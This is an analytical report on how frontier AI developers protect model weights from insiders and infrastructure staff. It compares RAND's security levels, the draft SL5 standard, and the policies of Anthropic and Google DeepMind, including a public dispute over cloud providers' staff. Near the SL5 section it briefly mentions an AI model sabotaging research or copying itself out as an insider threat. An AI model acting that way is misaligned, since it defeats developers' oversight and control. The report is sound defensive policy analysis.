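RAND put cybercrime syndicates and insiders together at SL3 because robust protection against either takes a similar investment, although the measures needed only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark therefore includes everything RAND thought necessary against either group. A developer could complete most of the measures against criminals first and look close to SL3 while its own administrators remained largely unconstrained.

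Public descriptions of SL3 can also omit insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a December 2026 Financial Times report, which cited two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. That would be some progress since May 2025, when Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2. But Faisal explains SL3 as enough to keep out cybercrime syndicates and other groups without state backing, with no mention of insiders. He also describes the scale as covering tampering, which RAND excluded. Readers can't tell from the ratings as he reports them whether anyone tested what a backup operator could take.

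### Disagreement over the strictest measures

On SL4 and SL5, the experts disagreed most sharply about measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND also found more agreement about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which ones mattered most. A developer that cannot afford every measure at once therefore gets little guidance on whether, for example, to supervise technicians before buying better monitoring.

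RAND suggests that SL3's restricted interfaces can ease the dispute over how few people should have access to the weights, because researchers who work through these interfaces cannot easily copy the file. The interfaces do little to restrict administrators, who work on the systems underneath. Unless hardware blocks their access, the number of people who can reach the weights cannot fall below the number needed to run the machines.

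### Rented machines

RAND's SL3 ban on third-party access to the weights allows cloud hosting only if the host does not count as a third party. RAND doubts that standard cloud services are secure enough for SL4.

RAND says little about the provider's staff partly because it covers only what AI developers can do themselves. A developer can choose its provider and negotiate a contract, but it doesn't hire or supervise the provider's staff. Because of the change at SL4, a developer that reached SL3 on ordinary rented machines would probably need a specialised service or its own facility to go further, and either could take years to arrange. RAND advises companies that must climb several levels within a few years to start on the slowest measures early.

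### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is working on those slow measures. The group says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it aims to produce a roadmap and standard for cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security that can withstand the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

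About 100 people contributed to the technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers and staff of colocation providers, which rent data centre space to other companies for their servers. RAND's list of interviewees had no category for colocation staff. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, although being listed does not imply endorsement.

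The draft standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thiergart and colleagues reprint NIST controls, fill in the choices that NIST leaves open and add their own guidance. For example, NIST tells organisations to restrict who may enter a facility without an escort but lets them choose the criterion. The draft requires the highest of its own clearances.

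This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. It leaves most ordinary controls to existing US government baselines, which later versions will map to SL5. A control's absence from this draft is therefore weaker evidence of a gap than its absence from a finished standard would be.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker resembling RAND's OC5, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research. They aim to protect the models that a developer selects for SL5, along with research and software that would help a rival build similar ones. They also aim to protect the models' inputs, which an attacker could poison, and their outputs, which an attacker could use to imitate the model.

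The developer gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on access to the protected models and to "security-critical infrastructure". The second criterion can put administrators in a high level even if they never use a model. SenL-5 is for weight custodians. When two people authorise an operation on the weights, at least one of them must be a custodian.

Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one US officials fill in for security clearances. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the developer also interviews the person and their referees. Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-5 also accept restrictions after they leave. Developers formally rescreen staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and monitor them in between. RAND's SL3 benchmark already includes screening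 every six months for staff with access to sensitive systems, so the draft requires less frequent screening.

Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter the protected areas, called Red Zones, without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort everyone else, including vendors, and log what they do. These rules are much clearer about outside technicians than RAND's SL5 rule that nobody may be alone with the system.

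It also creates a staffing problem. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. If both must hold SenL-5, a developer has to either clear its technicians to the same tier as its weight custodians or have custodians spend their shifts escorting technicians. The first option enlarges the most trusted group, which some of RAND's experts wanted to shrink. The second works only if the escort can recognise an altered network card when the technician installs it.

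Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against this attacker, and suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. RAND also expected SL5 to require such help, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. Thiergart and colleagues' draft leaves open how to screen foreign staff and how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

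**Facilities.** Red Zones follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on rooms for highly classified information. Thiergart and colleagues require continuous walls, floors and ceilings, interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in, and motion detectors inside. They ban wireless devices and microphones, and allow windows only where safety codes require them. The racks that run protected models need shielding that weakens electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power.

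The network inside has no outside connection. Machines with direct access to the weights are in separate "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code can run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set this limit, and they say the method works only if the model is much larger than the output staff need. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media, so somebody will have to carry disks between buildings, possibly with a full copy of the weights.

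The developer's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the facility. The draft lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification also does not solve the executive problem, because the certifier works for the company.

**Firmware and chips.** The draft protects against host administrators mainly through AI accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic. An accelerator receives encrypted data through its host, the ordinary server it is attached to. It blocks the host from the relevant memory before decrypting the data and doing the calculation, then encrypts the result before restoring the host's access. Someone with full control of the host should therefore see only encrypted data.

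This works only if the accelerator's firmware is genuine, because the firmware controls the block. The chip must reject any firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, even if an administrator with full access to the host tries to install it. This shifts trust to the manufacturer's staff. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection.

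They call for developers to screen outside hardware engineers, test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays, and extend their security terms to subcontractors. Developers must check suppliers down to the fourth and fifth tiers. Where two facilities connect, developers must use at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that one compromised supplier cannot expose the traffic.

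No current accelerator is fully suitable. According to the draft, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the host's processor, and commercial security claims exclude physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add the missing protections, so developers have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft covers sabotage, which RAND's levels set aside. Its goals include integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Signed code, genuine firmware and two-person authorisation would make it harder for an administrator to alter a model unnoticed. The draft also requires developers to hold outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening for poisoned content.

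The draft's coverage is incomplete, though. It acknowledges that no current method reliably detects poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. A developer may also choose which parts of ICD 705 to apply, depending on whether it is concerned only about theft or also about sabotage. The draft counts an AI model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat, but this version has no measures specifically against it. It also does not clearly cover an authorised person who uses a model for private ends, since they might leave the model unaltered, available and secret.

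The same marks as before show how the draft treats each layer. Hypervisors and management controllers do not appear in it by name.

| Layer | Mark for the layer | Mark for its staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application permissions and query log | Permissions named; query log silent | Implied | Two people must authorise privileged commands |
| Operating system and cluster | Named | Implied | The accelerator shuts out the host; positions are graded by access to critical infrastructure |
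| Hypervisor | Implied | Implied | A hypervisor is part of the host |
| Firmware and management controllers | Accelerator firmware named; management controllers silent | Named | Developers screen outside hardware engineers |
| Storage, backups and keys | Keys named; backups silent | Named | Weight custodians have their own tier |
| Building and hardware | Named | Named | Vendors and anyone else below SenL-5 need an escort |

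### RAND's 2026 report on know-how

In July 2026 RAND extended its framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if they have the computing power and skill to apply it. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

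The team held a workshop in May 2025 and consulted 20 experts, half of them remotely. The team identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five categories of attacker. These levels supplement the weight levels, and a company may choose different targets for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

Many more infrastructure staff are relevant to protecting insights than to protecting weights. Insights are found in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' laptops, so someone who runs the company's chat server may be able to read them without having access to a model. RAND includes IT staff and DevOps staff (who build and run the systems that deploy software) among those who may need to know a technique to apply it. It warns that the risk of a leak generally rises with the number of employees or contractors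 who work with an insight.

Its main answer is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that few individuals know the whole of anything important. RAND's outline of the levels does not set separate rules for administrators or contractors, so the general demands apply to them:

- **ISL1 and ISL2** mostly extend ordinary company security and the principle that people see only what they need for their work.
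- **ISL3** adds formal classification of information, an insider threat programme, divided networks and checks on suppliers.
- **ISL4 and ISL5** add isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, divided supply chains and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

Administrators are hard to compartmentalise. A company can divide its researchers into ten projects, but if all ten use one code server, the person who runs it may be able to read everything. RAND includes systems among the things to divide, which, read strictly, would mean giving sensitive projects separate servers with separate administrators. That would cost more and require more staff, but each administrator would have access to less.

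Limits on output protect insights much less than they protect weights. RAND's example SL3 server may release 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 67,000 words of text. Some insights fit into a few sentences, and a contractor could remember them.

The experts also rated threats involving people as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs. In the 2024 report, bribing staff scored only 1 out of 5 for the two weakest categories. The ratings aren't directly comparable, because the newer ones also cover employees who give something away by accident in conversation or at a conference. But they suggest that screening out disloyal staff would address only part of the problem.

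RAND again focuses on confidentiality and considers integrity and availability only where they affect it. The insight levels would therefore also not cover an engineer who quietly corrupts a training method without leaking anything.

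## Does Anthropic's policy cover infrastructure staff, including those of its cloud providers?

Anthropic's current policy covers the company's own infrastructure staff in general terms and does not mention its cloud providers' staff. An earlier version, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, excluded the risk from insiders with access to the machines that process model weights. In November 2025, a public dispute began over whether that exclusion extended to staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and two Anthropic employees took part.

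### The policy in force in December 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in mid-November. The policy lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if its competitors do not.

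The policy's strongest wording about insiders is in its recommendations, and it applies only once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. At that point, a developer should be able to argue that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Its controls should restrict employees and contractors, including the chief executive and the "most privileged technical employees", a phrase that would naturally include a host administrator. The recommendation mainly concerns insiders who misuse or alter a model, a threat that RAND's levels leave out. At the same threshold, Anthropic recommends security against theft roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

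Anthropic's plan for itself is vaguer. The company will maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it activated in May 2025 and which include "a number of noteworthy security controls". It also intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by insiders. These logs could record much of what a query log misses if they include host logins, backup jobs and firmware changes. The policy does not specify whether routine maintenance counts as a critical development activity.

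Some of the detail is in a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic aims to have the central logs by January 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for data centre physical security and platform security, which it said matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more "bare-metal" machines, which are physical servers without a cloud provider's hypervisor. On such machines, work that a provider's engineers used to do may pass to Anthropic's staff. The new goals are part of a longer list of improvements, and Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of that list by July 2027.

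The table covers Anthropic's own plans and the roadmap's headline goals, but not the industry recommendations. The staff column refers to people who work for Anthropic.

| Layer | Mark for the layer | Mark for its staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application permissions and query log | Named | Implied | Access controls for trusted users; monitoring of insiders |
| Operating system and cluster | Implied | Implied | Hardening of internal systems |
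| Hypervisor | Implied | Implied | Platform security |
| Firmware and management controllers | Implied | Implied | Platform security on bare-metal machines |
| Storage, backups and keys | Implied | Implied | General aim of preventing theft of models |
| Building and hardware | Named | Implied | Data centre physical security |

Anthropic's job advertisements are more specific than its policy. *Platform Hardware Security* is for an engineer to work on firmware, bootloaders (the programs that start an operating system) and attestation, which is signed proof from the hardware of what code a machine is running. *Data Center Security Engineer* is for a job on a team that protects the data centres used for Anthropic's models. Job advertisements aren't public commitments, but these two suggest that Anthropic is working on layers its policy doesn't name.

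Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under Version 3.4, each report must describe the security measures in place, and Anthropic must then either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. If a report described a control on storage administrators, Anthropic would break its own policy by dropping the control without reporting the change.

The risk reports have focused more on other subjects. The February 2026 report runs to about 100 pages, but the section on weight security in its chapter on chemical and biological weapons takes up less than one page. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, places a section on weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by AI models themselves. A separate report on sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 also covers weight security, but Anthropic limited that report to threats caused largely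 by the model's own actions. Anthropic may also redact details that would help an attacker.

None of the company's plans in Version 3.4 mention a cloud provider's employees. The closest provision requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, to check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. The officer could use that review to demand controls on a provider's engineers, but the policy gives no standard for those controls.

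### How Version 2.2 defined insiders

Version 2.0 of the policy, published in October 2024, replaced detailed requirements for ASL-3 security with an overall standard. Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the policy listed which attackers this covered. What the commitment required therefore depended heavily on that list.

By May 2025 the list included hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excluded about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using previously unknown software flaws.

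Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote, and it activated the ASL-3 standard later in May.

The definitions of basic and sophisticated insider risk depend on access, though the word "sophisticated" suggests skill. Oliver Habryka quoted them in a November 2025 post on LessWrong, the discussion forum he runs. Basic insider risk comes from someone who lacks "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". Sophisticated insider risk comes from someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insider risk and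 put sophisticated insider risk out of scope.

A highly skilled programmer with no route to the weights is therefore a basic insider, while an inexperienced operator who can log in to the right server is a sophisticated one. The definitions also overlap, because someone who has no access today but could request it tomorrow fits both. Applied to particular jobs, they give these results:

| Person | Result under the wording of Version 2.2 |
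|---|---|
| Accountant at Anthropic | Basic insider, so in scope |
| Researcher who can request access to servers that run the model | Sophisticated insider, so excluded |
| Administrator of those servers | Sophisticated insider, so excluded |
| Backup operator who cannot log in to those servers | Unclear: a backup system stores weights, but may not "process" them |
| Technician who can open the servers but has no login | Unclear: depends on whether physical access counts |
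| Cloud provider's hypervisor engineer | Excluded if "insider" includes people outside Anthropic |

The exclusion covers many of the infrastructure staff best placed to copy the model weights. It also makes ASL-3 weaker than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, because SL3 has no such exclusion.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it worried mainly about many users getting access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. Second, for AI that can do AI research, it worried mostly about the AI itself sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

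Part of the first reason depends on how many people the exclusion covers. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft a year is then about 0.7 percent with 75 people and about 22 percent with 2,500. If the group includes cloud providers' staff, its size is much harder to judge, because Anthropic does not hire them.

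The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders. According to a comment quoted in the thread under Habryka's post, criminal groups typically hack an insider's account and use that person's access. Defences that can't stop an administrator from stealing may not stop a criminal who has taken over her account. But some measures, such as physical security keys, make it harder for a remote criminal to log in as her without hindering her.

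### Where the ASL-3 controls act

When Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls and described a few, including two-party authorization for access to the weights, binary allowlisting (computers run only approved programs), and limits on egress (data leaving the environment where the weights are). Anthropic had published a longer list in October 2024 as a non-binding description of its plans, and said many of the measures were already in place. The table combines the two lists.

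| Control | Layer | Likely effect on infrastructure staff |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party authorization | Application permissions | Stops one person from getting access alone through the normal route, but may not stop someone who can read the memory or disk directly |
| Binary allowlisting | Operating system of staff computers | Blocks unapproved tools, but not the misuse of approved ones |
| Egress limits | Network around the cluster | Slow down a copy sent over the network, but not a disk that someone carries out |
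| Security team's review of infrastructure changes | Operating system and cluster | Makes it harder for an administrator to change a production system unnoticed |
| Audits of cloud configuration | Cluster and storage | Find Anthropic's own mistakes, but do not check the provider's staff |
| Fake model weights used as bait | Storage | May expose an administrator who looks for files to steal |
| Searches for intruders and listening devices | Building | Protect against technicians only if they include data centres |

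Anthropic's October 2024 plan was to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access that carried the fewest permissions needed. Anyone requesting access would have to give a reason, use a hardware security device and get an employee's approval. Fewer people could then copy the weights on any given day. Under Version 2.2, however, anyone who can request access is still a sophisticated insider, so the plan alone would not bring more people into scope.

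Egress limits are among the few controls Anthropic describes that could restrain an administrator whatever her permissions, but only if she can't change them. On its own network, Anthropic could put the limit on equipment that another team runs. In a rented data centre, the provider's network engineers may be able to remove it. Anthropic did not publish the maximum rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take, as they can with RAND's examples.

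None of the described controls clearly applies to hypervisors or server firmware. The hardware item in the October 2024 plan covers buying employees' computers and accessories from vetted manufacturers. Anthropic may well have controls for these layers among the 100 or more, but it would largely depend on cloud providers to operate them on their own machines.

### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

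Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably violating Version 2.2. He had sent the company roughly the same argument a month or two before he posted it. It has four premises:

1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep copies of Claude's weights on machines in their ordinary data centres.
2. Anthropic promised to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams, including any at those three companies.
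3. Those companies' employees are not "insiders", so the exclusion of sophisticated insiders does not apply to them.
4. With an executive's support, a competent team could physically reach the machines and take the weights.

Habryka inferred the first premise, about where the weights are, from the many Amazon and Google cloud regions that offer Claude and from Microsoft's announcement, on the day he posted, that it would offer Claude too. This is good evidence that the providers run the model, but the list of regions doesn't prove that each region has its own copy of the weights, because a provider could forward requests elsewhere. Nobody in the thread disputed the premise.

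Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and has made no exceptions. He could not discuss specific partners. If Anthropic uses the same standard everywhere, its exclusion of sophisticated insiders applies everywhere too. Clinton's statement therefore does not establish whether the protections would stop a cloud provider's own staff.

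Habryka asked whether Clinton meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with senior executives' backing. Habryka says Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

Version 2.2 puts corporate espionage teams in scope without exempting any company. The clause about roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources is one possible exemption, but Habryka thought it did not fit, because a team inside the data centre would not need a new attack that uses unknown flaws. He also doubted that the list could stay near ten if it included every organisation as capable as Amazon or Google.

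Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, replied that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely. He guessed there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

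The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought even that was far too high. In a Twitter exchange that Habryka reproduced, Hodak argued that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, would probably send executives to prison and would permanently damage the company. Habryka answered that executives sometimes commit serious crimes under pressure, as in Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

Habryka also sketched a situation in which theft might be profitable. In it, 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, a theft makes having it 10 percent more likely, and the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent. The expected gain is then about 3 percent of the company's value. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, the theft is profitable only if getting caught would cost less than 30 percent of the company's value. Hodak would presumably put the cost much higher, and the calculation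 omits the executives' personal risk of prison.

But whether Anthropic kept its promise doesn't depend on how likely an attempt is, because Anthropic promised protection against classes of attacker without limiting this to attackers who are likely to try. A low probability is a good reason to exclude these companies' teams from the list, and Habryka said he would find such an exclusion reasonable if the policy stated it clearly.

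Most of the thread was about whether cloud staff are insiders. Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. He said that the five to fifteen people he had consulted agreed, as did Claude and Google's Gemini when he asked them. The people's views are better evidence than the chatbots' answers, although he chose the people himself.

Karnofsky read "insider" more broadly, citing a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. He considered people with authorised access a natural category because securing a system against any of them is difficult, whoever employs them. A company also has reasons to keep this group small and vet its members. RAND's definition of OC3 is closer to Habryka's reading, since it refers to insiders within the organisation.

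Anthropic's explanation for Version 2.2 also supports Habryka. In it, Anthropic justifies the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft and does not mention partners' staff. If Anthropic meant the exclusion to cover cloud providers' staff, the explanation left out a group that may be large.

Habryka and the people he asked had expected the exclusion to cover about 50 to 100 people, but he estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone at the providers with access to the relevant systems. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought that the definition would cover fewer outsiders than Anthropic insiders.

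Version 2.2 of the policy refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, whereas Karnofsky was talking about authorised access to the weights themselves. A data centre manager may have access to those systems without being authorised to access the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been using the narrower meaning and that, even after asking around, he was "not sure" why the policy was worded differently.

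His narrower meaning of "sophisticated insider" undermines the claim that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. If only people with authorised access to the weights are sophisticated insiders, most cloud technicians and managers are not, and Anthropic must protect the weights against them. Karnofsky accepted this. He said the attackers in scope included partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

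Habryka also argued that if the heads of rival companies counted as authorised insiders, Anthropic could give them unencrypted weights without breaching its policy. Karnofsky replied that a theft by someone out of scope would still be a security incident. That is true, but the policy would not commit Anthropic to preventing it.

**Is physical access enough?** Habryka argued that an executive could have staff alter the access logs, or direct a new copy of Claude to a machine the team controlled. The team could then read the weights from the machine's memory. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in these data centres or entry records the provider could not change. He also pointed to an Anthropic paper that set out the requirements for secure processing, and said that most of them were not yet standard in data centres.

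Another participant answered that standing next to a server does not give someone access to its data. The participant cited Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed to keep its operators from accessing customers' data, and an outside audit that supported the design. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success.

The participant described Nitro as a defence against individual operators who try to bypass controls. The attackers Habryka described have the company's backing, and might be able to change the systems or procedures that constrain an ordinary technician. An audit of the normal design is therefore good evidence that Nitro would stop a lone technician, but weaker evidence that it would stop the company itself. Neither side offered a test on machines that hold Claude's weights.

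Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and that more attackers could therefore reach the weights there. He based this on Microsoft's general reputation as he understood it, so the suspicion adds little to his case.

### What the thread settled

Anthropic's representatives stated that the ASL-3 standard applies in clouds, and Karnofsky clarified whom he understood it to cover. By the end of the exchange, he and Habryka both thought Anthropic was obliged to protect the weights from cloud staff who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic did so, while Karnofsky thought it probably did.

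Nobody established how many people at the providers have authorised access to the weights. Habryka finally estimated that hundreds of people outside Anthropic, or perhaps only tens, had both motive and opportunity. He and Karnofsky also disagreed on the natural meaning of "insider". Habryka was 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would side with him, but Karnofsky remained unconvinced.

Habryka has a strong case that the policy's wording was unclear, because someone who works on the policy had understood a central definition differently from its text. His case that Anthropic broke the policy is weaker, because it depends on whether the providers' controls would fail, and the people who know most about those controls could not discuss them. His main concern was whether outsiders could rely on the policy at all. He did not call Anthropic's choice reckless, and said he was not even sure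 whether good security at Anthropic would benefit the world.

### What Version 3 changed

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the commitment. He also doubted that the policy should contain so much specific detail, because it is hard to predict which measures will matter most. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that Anthropic published in February 2026, reflects his doubt about detail more than his wish to clarify or revise the commitment.

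The rewrite dropped the list of attackers in scope, the definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders, and the requirement to document how models will meet the security criteria in a partner's environment. Anthropic has not restored any of these in the changes it has logged since then, up to Version 3.4. The current text uses "insiders" several times without defining the word. It counts AI systems as well as humans as insiders, but does not specify whose employees the humans are.

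The old exclusion of sophisticated insiders may survive in practice, because Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. It designed those protections for a standard that excluded such insiders, and Version 3.4 does not state whether the protections must now stop them. In its roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects that they will keep the company highly protected against most attackers, but warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future ones. Habryka's argument would therefore be much harder to repeat against Version 3.4, in which Anthropic makes fewer definite promises that it could break.

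Anthropic plans to monitor insiders, but it declines to commit unconditionally to the recommendation that controls cover everyone up to the chief executive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the rewritten policy's treatment of insiders and wrote that security must now protect against them. If he meant Anthropic's own obligations, that overstates them.

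Anthropic does commit to following the recommendations more closely in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, AI that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make the same argument, it will match their overall level of protection. Neither commitment clearly applies if Anthropic has close competitors with weak security, the situation Mowshowitz considered most likely.

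Mowshowitz also objected that Version 3 depends on trust, because Anthropic would presumably decide for itself whether its arguments are strong enough. Anthropic also decides what "insider" means, since its Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. An outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not assess substantive outcomes, such as whether a cloud technician could copy the weights.

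In February 2026, Anthropic considered stronger measures as candidates for ambitious security research, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One was a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development. Another was a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles, and a third would have made staff use models only through restricted interfaces, without handling the raw weights. All three would have been directly relevant to infrastructure staff, but Anthropic chose two other projects.

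For one of them, Anthropic built a small prototype of how its work might run under extreme security, including on isolated networks. In October 2026 it reported progress on the software side but said the work "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls". The prototype therefore tested little that would restrain a data centre technician. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, although in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

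The other project checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. This check could reveal that an administrator had secretly replaced the model with an altered version. Anthropic has a prototype running on live traffic. During the work, it also began to sign all its internal token traffic (the text fragments its models read and write), and the signing has caught one harmless error. Checking outputs does not prevent theft, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

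## What do Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both count insiders among the threats to their models. Google DeepMind cites RAND's security levels but does not specify most of the measures, while OpenAI lists the controls it requires without tying them to a level. Neither Google DeepMind's levels nor OpenAI's list mentions hypervisor engineers, storage administrators or data centre technicians.

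### The levels Google DeepMind recommends

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets five thresholds called critical capability levels. Each describes an ability that could raise the risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions, and each has a recommended security level.

| Threshold | What a model at the threshold can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional severe harm | 2+ |
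| Cyber | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | Make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

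Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's addition to RAND's scale. It starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and against well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. Google DeepMind also tracks two lower thresholds. It recommends no security level for these and judges for itself whether the security is adequate.

Google DeepMind describes each recommendation as the minimum that AI developers in general should apply to such models, and says its own security may commonly exceed it. Its commitment is looser, because it will accept the risk of developing or deploying a model further if the weights have the recommended protection or if it "otherwise" assesses the protection as adequate. For example, it may do so if the protection at least matches that of other models with similar capabilities, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

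The ground about matching other models could weaken level 3 considerably. If a Google model sped up AI research enough to reach that threshold while Google's closest rivals protected equally capable models slightly below SL3, Google could also stay below level 3 without breaking its policy. (The Financial Times' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026.) If its rivals had the same rule, none of them would have to improve first. Google DeepMind argues that stronger security brings little benefit when similar models are publicly available with weaker protection. This is a good argument if anyone can download a similar model, but a weaker one if the rivals also keep their weights secret, because each poorly guarded copy then gives thieves another chance.

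Google DeepMind also says that the whole field "must" adopt level 4 at the threshold for automating AI research. It expects that level to hinder innovation substantially, and it doesn't say what it would do if its competitors refused to adopt it.

### Goals without the benchmark

Google DeepMind adopts the outcomes that define RAND's levels but not the benchmarks. It describes its own levels as "generally aligned" with RAND's and specifies in a footnote that this refers to RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures.

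Google DeepMind therefore doesn't commit to dedicated machines, frequent searches of the premises or RAND's deadlines for firmware updates. Google may well do all of this and more, but outsiders can't use RAND's list to check whether it has kept its commitment.

For infrastructure staff, though, committing to SL3's outcome can be stricter than committing to RAND's list of measures. The outcome has no exception for particular jobs, whereas a company could apply the measures without changing a backup operator's access. But an outcome is much harder to verify. An auditor can find out when staff last updated the firmware, but can only estimate whether the system would withstand an attack by a determined backup operator.

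This reasoning doesn't work at level 2+, which applies to three of the five thresholds. RAND excludes insiders from SL2, so it provides no outcome for Google DeepMind to adopt. The only definition is Google DeepMind's statement that the extra measures are "designed to address risks from insider threats", which doesn't specify how often an insider should fail.

The measures are also only examples of what level 2+ "may include":

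- a dedicated team for insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for "personnel with sensitive access"
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- tests that simulate well-resourced attackers
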